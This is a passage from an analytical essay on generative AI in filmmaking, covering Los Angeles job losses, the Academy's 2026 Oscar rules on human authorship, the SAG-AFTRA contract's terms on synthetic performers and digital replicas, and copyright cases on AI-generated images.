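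### The end of the streaming boom and filming abroad

Streaming services had been competing to make more shows than their subscribers could pay for. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019 and 539 in 2022, but only 414 in 2025, according to a Los Angeles County report described in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). Making 125 fewer series a year puts many crews out of work, even if AI plays no part.

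Los Angeles also lost work to other places. Its film and television industry had 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, down 36.3% from the 2022 peak, and the county's production of cinema films had fallen by 52% since 2019. The report attributes more than three-quarters of the fall in films to lost market share, meaning that producers made the films elsewhere. In the second quarter of 2026, location shooting in the area fell by 12.7% from a year earlier, to 4,711 shoot days, according to *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026).

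Much of the work has left the United States. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* summarises a report commissioned by several Hollywood unions. The share of the major studios' film cast and crew who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%. For television, it fell from 86% to 58%. The unions and the county both want governments to spend money on keeping production at home, so they have some reason to stress this cause of job losses. But a shoot's move abroad is much easier to observe than an AI system's effect on a budget, and these declines are very large.

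Los Angeles County made about 98 streaming series in 2025, up from about 90 in 2019, before the boom, yet its film and television industry had 21.3% fewer jobs. Its share of American streaming series fell from 34.6% to 23.6% over the same period. The loss of cinema films probably explains much of the drop in jobs, and shorter seasons may explain some more. If each production also needed fewer people, AI could be one of the reasons, though the report doesn't measure that.

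### Attempts to isolate the effect of AI

Two reports from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about creative jobs in general, largely from the same agency's data. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, relied on the data journalist Joseph Politano, who had counted more than 200,000 American creative jobs lost in four years. The losses are real, but the only link to AI in the article is timing. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) studied California, where creative employment had fallen by 114,000 since late 2022, and declared that AI wasn't responsible. Otis, an art school in Los Angeles, at least tested the idea. (Foundations and arts groups sponsored the report, and the college has an obvious interest in there being jobs for its graduates.)

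Its main method, shift-share analysis, divides a change in employment into national, industry and regional parts. Suppose California starts with 1,000 film jobs. If total American employment grows by 4%, the national part is a gain of 40 jobs, which would bring California to 1,040. If film jobs across the country fall by 10%, we'd expect California to have only 900, so the industry part is a loss of 140. If California actually ends up with 850, the remaining loss of 50 is the regional part, attributed to local causes such as high rents.

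Otis attributed half of California's loss, or 57,000 jobs, to regional causes. It also found that California hadn't done especially badly in the industries most exposed to AI, which is decent evidence that AI didn't cause the regional half. But if AI had taken work from editors all over the country, shift-share analysis would count their jobs in the industry part and couldn't separate them from jobs lost to cancelled series.

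Otis's other test is more useful. Researchers score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, and Otis looked at the most exposed quarter of creative occupations. Jobs in that quarter, including those of writers and artists, had grown, while jobs for actors and dancers had declined. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, we'd expect the reverse. But the scores date from 2021 to 2024, and one of them measures only what language models can do, so they may be a poor measure of how exposed visual-effects artists are to today's video generators.

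*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) gives more reason to suspect that AI has led to job losses. Employment in film, music, publishing and broadcasting fell by 6.0% between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024, while it rose by 3.9% on average in other industries. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which would normally be fairly strong evidence that something new had affected the creative industries in late 2022. But the streaming boom ended at almost exactly the same time, and two big strikes followed, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall, if any, was due to AI.

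Palmedo and colleagues also looked at job advertisements that asked for AI skills. In film and sound recording, more of these advertisements went with fewer jobs for people who had never gone to college, and this link became stronger after late 2022. Graduates did better. The pattern might mean that companies hire a few AI specialists and let other people go, but the researchers say they haven't shown what caused it.

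Freelance websites show AI's effect on jobs more clearly because strikes and tax credits hardly affect them. Hui and colleagues (2024) compared freelancers in occupations such as writing and design with freelancers whose work ChatGPT and image generators could do less well. After those tools came out, the first group got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. These are early effects on small commissions, and a film crew is a very different workforce. But a storyboard artist on short contracts may be more like these freelancers than like a studio employee.

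### What film workers and artists report

Otis also interviewed more than 20 people who work in visual effects, animation, editing and software. They described AI as reliable at jobs with a right answer, such as painting out the wires that hold up a stunt performer, but much worse at anything that needed a particular style. The owner of one visual-effects company said that a well-known television production had 15 artists "fixing the AI", and that their wages cancelled out whatever money the AI had saved.

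Otis College reports that nobody it interviewed described AI as replacing an entire role. But it also quotes a video editor whose employer no longer had the budget for an assistant editor, but had "heard all about these great tools". For the person who would have been hired, this is very close to replacement. Experienced editors often began as assistants, so cutting those jobs could eventually leave fewer "talented and experienced" people, even if none of them are fired.

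Another video editor kept quiet about using AI for fear of looking "expendable". If many people do the same, employers and researchers will underestimate how much work is done with AI. Counts of jobs lost to AI will be too high if producers blame it for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

Artists outside film tell similar stories. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) describes a short film based on a survey of more than 2,000 American arts graduates. A client asked one artist to recreate an AI-generated picture in her own style, and a motion-graphics designer was certain he would lose his job. In Britain, University of Cambridge researchers surveyed 258 published novelists in 2025. Of these, 39% said AI had already reduced their income, and 51% thought it would probably replace their work entirely. Novelists with a grievance may have been more likely to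 answer, and it is hard for writers to know why they didn't get a commission. But artists and novelists can report lost work that payroll counts leave out.

Many film workers would accept AI under certain conditions. The crew union IATSE welcomes it as a tool for its members as long as none of them lose their jobs, according to Duke University. The Art Directors Guild was less accepting, and rebuked Scorsese. For workers in Los Angeles, the industry's general decline is a more immediate problem. One worker whom Bushman (2026) interviewed for *President Trump says 'Hollywood is dead.'* called it "a dying industry", a year after California increased its tax credits for filming.

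### A forecast for 2026

The target date of the best-known forecast of AI's effect on film jobs has now arrived. In January 2024, The Animation Guild's *Future Unscripted*, a report by the consultancy CVL Economics, predicted that generative AI would affect about 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4% of the total, The Decoder reported. CVL had surveyed 300 entertainment executives. The Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association and other artists' groups paid for the work while campaigning for limits on AI.

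Most of the 103,900 production jobs lost since October 2022 were gone before CVL published its forecast, so that total doesn't show that the forecast came true. Production lost about 45,000 jobs from all causes between January 2024 and February 2026. The official figures can't refute the forecast either, because it covered a wider industry than the official count of production jobs, and "affected" can include an editor who keeps her job but now spends half the day correcting software's output. CVL also worked on the Los Angeles County report of November 2026, which attributes the county's lost film production mainly to competition from other places.

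Otis expects most of AI's effect on creative jobs to come later, and companies are preparing for it. Netflix has spent $600 million on InterPositive, which makes AI tools for film-makers, and Digital Journal's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reports that other Hollywood companies are forming partnerships with AI start-ups. If these tools reduce crews, the clearest sign would be fewer workers per film among films of similar size and budget. A drop in total employment wouldn't be enough evidence, because employment also falls when a studio cancels a series or moves one abroad.

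## How the Oscars, the actors' union and copyright law define human work

DiCaprio never said how much of a work has to come from a human. Organisations that award prizes, negotiate actors' pay or register copyrights have to decide this, because film-makers ask them about particular films. Three American bodies have set out rules on it since the start of 2025: the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, in its contract with the studios; and the US Copyright Office. All three want a human involved, but for different purposes, and a film can meet one body's rules but not another's.

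### The Academy's rules on AI

The Academy adopted its first rule on generative AI in April 2025, a month after Adrien Brody won his Oscar for *The Brutalist*. Its rulebook, published that month, says that AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination" and tells voters to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship" (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, 2025).

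These two instructions are hard to combine. Suppose two films have equally good storms, but an effects artist built one by hand and the other came from a prompt. A voter who ignores the tools should rate them equally, but a voter who considers authorship may prefer the storm that a person designed. The instructions are compatible if the tool doesn't matter but the number of decisions a person made does, which is close to Ted Chiang's view. But voters often couldn't know that number, because the Academy didn't require film-makers to disclose their use of AI, as Rottenberg notes in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship*.

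On 1 May 2026 the Academy approved stricter rules for the 99th Oscars, which will take place on 14 March 2027. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) contains three changes that concern AI:

- Only acting roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" are eligible.
- Screenplays must be "human-authored".
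- The Academy may ask for more information about how a film used generative AI and about its human authorship.

The 2025 wording remains in force alongside them, according to disassociated's *Only films with human actors, writers, will be eligible for Oscar nomination* (2026), a blog post that quotes the clauses. So the Academy now excludes AI work in acting and writing before anyone votes, but still leaves the matter to voters in categories such as editing and visual effects. Its president, Lynette Howell Taylor, said that "humans have to be at the center of the creative process", a view similar to DiCaprio's.

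The Academy's clause doesn't define "human-authored." A script would surely still qualify if the screenwriter took one joke from a language model. It might or might not qualify if the model drafted all 110 pages and the screenwriter rewrote every line of dialogue but kept the plot. The Academy sets numerical thresholds in other rules. An animated feature needs animation in at least 75% of its running time, and an international film needs more than half of its dialogue in a language other than English. A percentage would work badly for authorship, because a writer could replace every sentence the software wrote and still use the software's ending.

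In *Most mainstream films already use AI* (2026), the Australian academics Daniel Binns and Meg Thomas argue that the rules miss most of the AI in mainstream films, including its use in scheduling, budgeting, cleaning up sound, dubbing and first-pass editing. It makes sense for an awards body to ignore scheduling. Leaving out first-pass editing is stranger, because an editor decides which take the audience sees and how long a look lasts, and Chiang thought that making choices of this kind made someone an artist.

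### The "Affidavit of Human Origin"

Producers will have to sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" under penalty of disqualification, according to The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars*, which says this is how the new rules will be enforced. The Academy's announcement of 1 May doesn't mention an affidavit, and neither do the clauses on eligibility, acting and writing quoted by disassociated. The Academy's *Rule Sixteen Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award* lists the materials entrants in that category must submit for the 99th Oscars. They include online forms, full credits, the director's photograph and proof of a cinema release, but no affidavit.

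The affidavit probably doesn't exist, at least under that name, though the online forms might ask for a declaration about AI that the rules don't describe. The story may have come from an older requirement, because the Academy's 2025 rulebook already required every credited producer to sign the entry form. The stated reason, which didn't involve AI, was to make sure producers knew the criteria and deadlines.

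Without an affidavit, the Academy has to rely on its right to ask questions, and under the clause it asks them only "if questions arise". The Academy might never question a writer who quietly used a language model for half a script.

### Tilly Norwood and the AI Val Kilmer

The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, a character that the production company Particle6 presents as a young actress. Its founder, Eline Van der Velden, caused an uproar in September 2025 by saying that talent agents were interested in signing the character. In March 2026, a post on Tilly's Instagram account said "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* mentioned the post in its report on the acting rule, which clearly excludes Tilly because no human performs the role.

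Eligibility would be harder to decide if Particle6 hired an actress to play a whole part in a motion-capture suit and then used AI to put Tilly's face over hers. A human would have consented to and performed the role, so the actress might well be eligible, though any nomination would go to her and not to Tilly.

Val Kilmer's role in *As Deep as the Grave*, a film about the archaeologists Ann and Earl Morris, is a harder case. The director, Coerte Vorhees, cast Kilmer as a Catholic priest, but Kilmer became too ill to film the part and died in 2025. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) reports that the film-makers then used generative AI to create the performance. They say that Kilmer's estate approved this, supplied materials and was paid.

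The Academy declined to say whether the performance would be eligible. Its chief executive, Bill Kramer, promised only to review it on a "case-by-case basis", according to Mouriquand in *Oscars*. But the wording of the rule fairly clearly excludes it. The rule requires both a human performance and the performer's consent, and Kilmer never performed the role. His estate's approval can't make up for that. If a stand-in acted the scenes and software replaced his face, the human performance was the stand-in's, and it would be odd to nominate Kilmer for it.

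Nobody will have to decide this for the coming ceremony, the 99th Oscars, because films must open in 2026 to compete and the producers expect to release *As Deep as the Grave* in 2027. The Academy revises its rules every year, so different rules may apply to the performance.

The rule doesn't say how much software may change a human performance. Brody would presumably still qualify for *The Brutalist*, because software adjusted only his Hungarian. An actor who gave a flat reading and let software add the tears would be much harder to judge. "Demonstrably" suggests that the film-makers would have to prove what the actor did, perhaps with the original footage.

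### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

The Academy has already had to judge a feature whose images were all made with generative AI. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science-fiction anthology film by Fable Studio and Zack London, who posts videos as Gossip Goblin. About 31 people made it, and it opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Fable had entered it for Best Animated Feature.

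The rules for that award don't mention AI, but they define an animated film as one in which someone creates movement for characters or objects "by any human means", as Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) pointed out before the decision. On a generous reading, typing a prompt is a human means, and the credits also name designers and animation leads. On a stricter reading, someone has to create the movement, not just request it. Animators have long used 3D software that fills in the frames between the main poses they set, but a video generator can choose the poses too.

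The Academy rejected the entry. Martins (2026), in *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar*, reports that the film was missing from the record list of 38 contenders published on 23 November. The most likely reason is the definition of animation. The article's headline describes the decision as Hollywood closing its doors to cinema without human participation, which is unfair to the 31 people involved in the film.

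El Khyat (2026) reports in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* that the producer, Edward Saatchi, intended to appeal. The 2025 rulebook permits no appeals, but the Academy has changed its mind before. In 2022 it initially rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* because animators had traced some of it from live action. The film-makers argued that they had used the technique in less than a fifth of the film, and only for the characters' outlines, and the Academy accepted it.

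The decision suggests that "neither help nor harm" is less neutral than it sounds. AI-generated movement throughout a film can apparently keep it out of the animation category, although an AI-generated storm behind a real actress doesn't affect eligibility. A film excluded from animation may still qualify in other categories. People reportedly wrote the script of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, so the screenplay could meet the writing rule even though the pictures failed the animation rule.

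### The actors' contract of 2026

SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new contract with the major studios in June 2026, with 91.42% of votes in favour. Turnout was 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so about 17.6% of eligible members voted for it. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, so any flaws in its AI terms may last for four years.

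The contract treats synthetic performers and digital replicas differently. A digital replica is an AI-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice, like the one of Kilmer. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the contract's definition of a "Synthetic", which is narrower than one might expect. A character counts only if all of these are true:

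- Generative AI created it.
- The producer has hired no human performer for the role.
- The producer means it to pass for a human performer, and it clearly does.
- Nobody could recognise it as a particular real performer.
- No human supplies the voice.

If a producer hires a person to read a character's lines, the character therefore isn't a Synthetic, however artificial its face. The AI-generated soldiers and statesmen in Aronofsky's *On This Day… 1776* had human voices, so they wouldn't count. An obvious cartoon wouldn't count either.

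If a character does count, the studios say they don't intend to use it in a human role that a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must notify the union and bargain over the character's use. If the union thinks a producer has broken these commitments, it can take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept, and seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

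Nobody has defined "significant additional value". But the contract requires the producer to show that the Synthetic adds something a digital replica could not, so saving an actor's wages isn't the relevant comparison. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, explained in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that if a producer says a fall is too dangerous for any actor, the union will ask why a replica of a member can't take it. He sees very little difference between what replicas and Synthetics can do. If he is right, few producers could pass this test, except perhaps when the character is itself artificial.

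People had expected the union to demand a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", under which a producer using a synthetic performer would pay the union whatever a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter. For a role worth $20,000, the tax would have cost the producer $20,000, removing any saving on wages. Under the contract, a producer who expects to lose one arbitration in four would face the same average cost if damages were $80,000. If damages were only $20,000, the average cost would be $5,000, and using a synthetic performer might still save money.

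The producer also has to allow for delay, since Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. He argues that uncertainty is itself a deterrent. That seems right for a cautious studio with a release date to meet, but less so for a company that wants to establish a low threshold for "significant". An early ruling in such a company's favour would weaken the rule for everybody.

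With digital replicas the contract is mainly about consent and pay. It tightens the rules from 2023 in several ways:

- A replica that a studio builds from a film's own footage now has the same protection as one built from a body scan.
- When a producer uses a replica that someone else made, the performer must get at least the daily minimum rate, and also residuals (payments for reuse) if an ordinary performance would earn them.
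- For films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio needs the actor's consent before using a replica to dub the performance into another language.
- Studios can't use replicas to replace striking actors where the use would need the actor's consent.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that studios also need an "articulable business reason" before they ask to scan anyone, but the agents' summary adds that they don't have to volunteer that reason.

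When producers have to justify using a Synthetic, the contract allows "Digital Replication" to count as human performance. An actor who licenses her face for a fee but does no acting has therefore supplied a human performance under this part of the contract, though the Academy would hardly accept it as one that could win an Oscar. Each position makes sense for the body that took it. The union exists to get its members hired and paid, and producers who use a replica still have to pay a real person.

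### Copyright and the question of control

Under American law, copyright in a work belongs at first to its author, or to the author's employer. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter.

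Thaler lost in the district court in 2023 and again in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2025. The appeals judges relied on the text of the Copyright Act, which makes little sense if an author can be a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to the author's widow or widower, and an owner who sells it has to sign the transfer. A machine doesn't have a lifespan like a person's, and it can't marry or sign a document. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

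In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the appeals court to consider it. The ruling therefore applies to the bot's soul covers, but it leaves open whether Ben, who spent a month on his, could be an author.

In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, at least with the systems then available. The office compared the user to someone who commissions a painting and gives the painter ideas. In one example, a long prompt asked for a cat in a dressing gown, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the software added a human hand that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

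In the office's view, revising a prompt and trying again doesn't help, because it is only rolling the dice again. But a person can own the copyright in a drawing she feeds into the system, to the extent that it remains visible in the output. She can also own the copyright in creative changes she makes afterwards, and in a creative selection or arrangement of generated material. In 2023, for example, the office registered Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* for its text and for the arrangement of words and pictures, but not for the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney produced.

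This gives odd results for Ben. His repeated requests for a less confident singer came close to what Collingwood meant by expression, but the Copyright Office would not protect them. He could perhaps protect his splicing, even though it might be quite mechanical. (He would also need permission to use "Bonita Applebum".)

Jason Allen is trying to overturn the Copyright Office's position. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the office that he had tried at least 624 versions of his prompt. The office was willing to consider his later Photoshop edits, but only if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated. Allen refused, and sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked the judge to decide *Allen v. Perlmutter* without a trial, and as of early 2026 the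 court had not ruled.

Allen's best argument is that copyright law protects photographs. In 1884 the Supreme Court decided that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, costume and light. The Copyright Office can answer that Sarony saw his arrangement before he pressed the shutter, while Allen couldn't see his image until the software had generated it from his words.

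The problem with Allen's copyright claim must be how thinly his choices were spread over the picture, rather than their number. Measured in bits, as Bennett Miller's choices were, 624 picks from Midjourney's usual four pictures would come to about 1,250, the equivalent of roughly 225 words of English, and the prompts would add more. Copyright protects much shorter poems. But a poet chooses every word, whereas Allen never considered most of his picture's millions of dots separately.

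A Chinese court has accepted an argument much like Allen's. In *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023, Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger took it to illustrate a poem. The court agreed that software can't be an author, but found that Li was one because he had chosen the prompts and settings and kept adjusting them until the picture suited him. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70. Li won copyright in the whole picture, which the American office had refused Allen two months earlier.

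Chinese courts don't protect every AI picture. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang denied copyright to a designer who couldn't document how she had developed her pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. The Beijing judges and the Copyright Office both require a human author, but they disagree over whether someone who prompts repeatedly is shaping the picture or waiting for a good one. The Beijing view is more plausible when the system follows instructions closely. The office has acknowledged that its answer might change if users gain better control over the output.

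### One film under all three sets of rules

Suppose a woman writes a ghost story without AI. She then uses AI to generate all the images for a film of it in a realistic style, edits them herself, and gives the leading role to a digital replica of a well-known actor. He has agreed to this and she has paid him, but he never acts a scene or records a line. A studio that has signed the SAG-AFTRA contract produces the film and opens it in cinemas.

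| Part of the film | The Academy | SAG-AFTRA's contract | US copyright law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human script | Eligible for a writing award | Not its concern, since writers have their own union | Protected |
| AI-generated images | No bar in general, but they may keep the film out of the animation category | No restriction, unless they include a Synthetic | Her arrangement of them is protected, but most single images aren't |
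| Digital replica in the lead | Almost certainly not eligible for an acting award | Allowed, with the actor's consent and pay | Doesn't cover his face or voice, which other laws may protect |

She could win an Oscar for the script, but the film's star can't be nominated. She could also stop anyone from selling copies of the film, but perhaps not from printing one of her haunted corridors on a T-shirt. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) quotes the Copyright Office as saying that a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds still has copyright as a whole, even if those parts have none separately. Her film uses AI for much more than effects and backgrounds, so its protection would depend more on the script and the editing.

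When she registers the film, she will have to disclaim the generated parts. If a film uses AI in hundreds of shots, someone has to track which ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Generative AI and the Future of Authorship* (2025) advises studios to know where AI enters their work so that they can own and register it. This may be a stronger reason to keep records than anything the Academy has done, because a studio loses money if it can't prove what it owns. Scorsese's storyboards would not raise this problem because none of the generated frames appear in the film.

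If the actor recorded his own lines, the case for an acting nomination would be stronger, because he would at least have performed the voice. If she replaced him with an invented face and a generated voice, her copyright protection would hardly change, but the studio would have to bargain with the union and show "significant additional value". If a language model wrote the script, she would lose her chance of a writing award and most of what she could protect by copyright.

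None of these decisions depends on whether the film is art. The Academy also rejects features that appear on a streaming service before they reach a cinema, though an early release doesn't change whether a film is art. Copyright protects instruction manuals, but Duchamp probably couldn't have claimed it in *Fountain*, since he didn't design the urinal. The actors' contract applies the same terms regardless of a production's artistic quality.

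Someone who accepts Dickie's institutional theory of art might give the Academy more authority than this, because the Academy is as much a part of the art world as a museum is. But Dickie didn't require art to win a prize, and Fable put *Gods Don't Give Gifts* forward for appreciation by showing it to a paying audience in Los Angeles.
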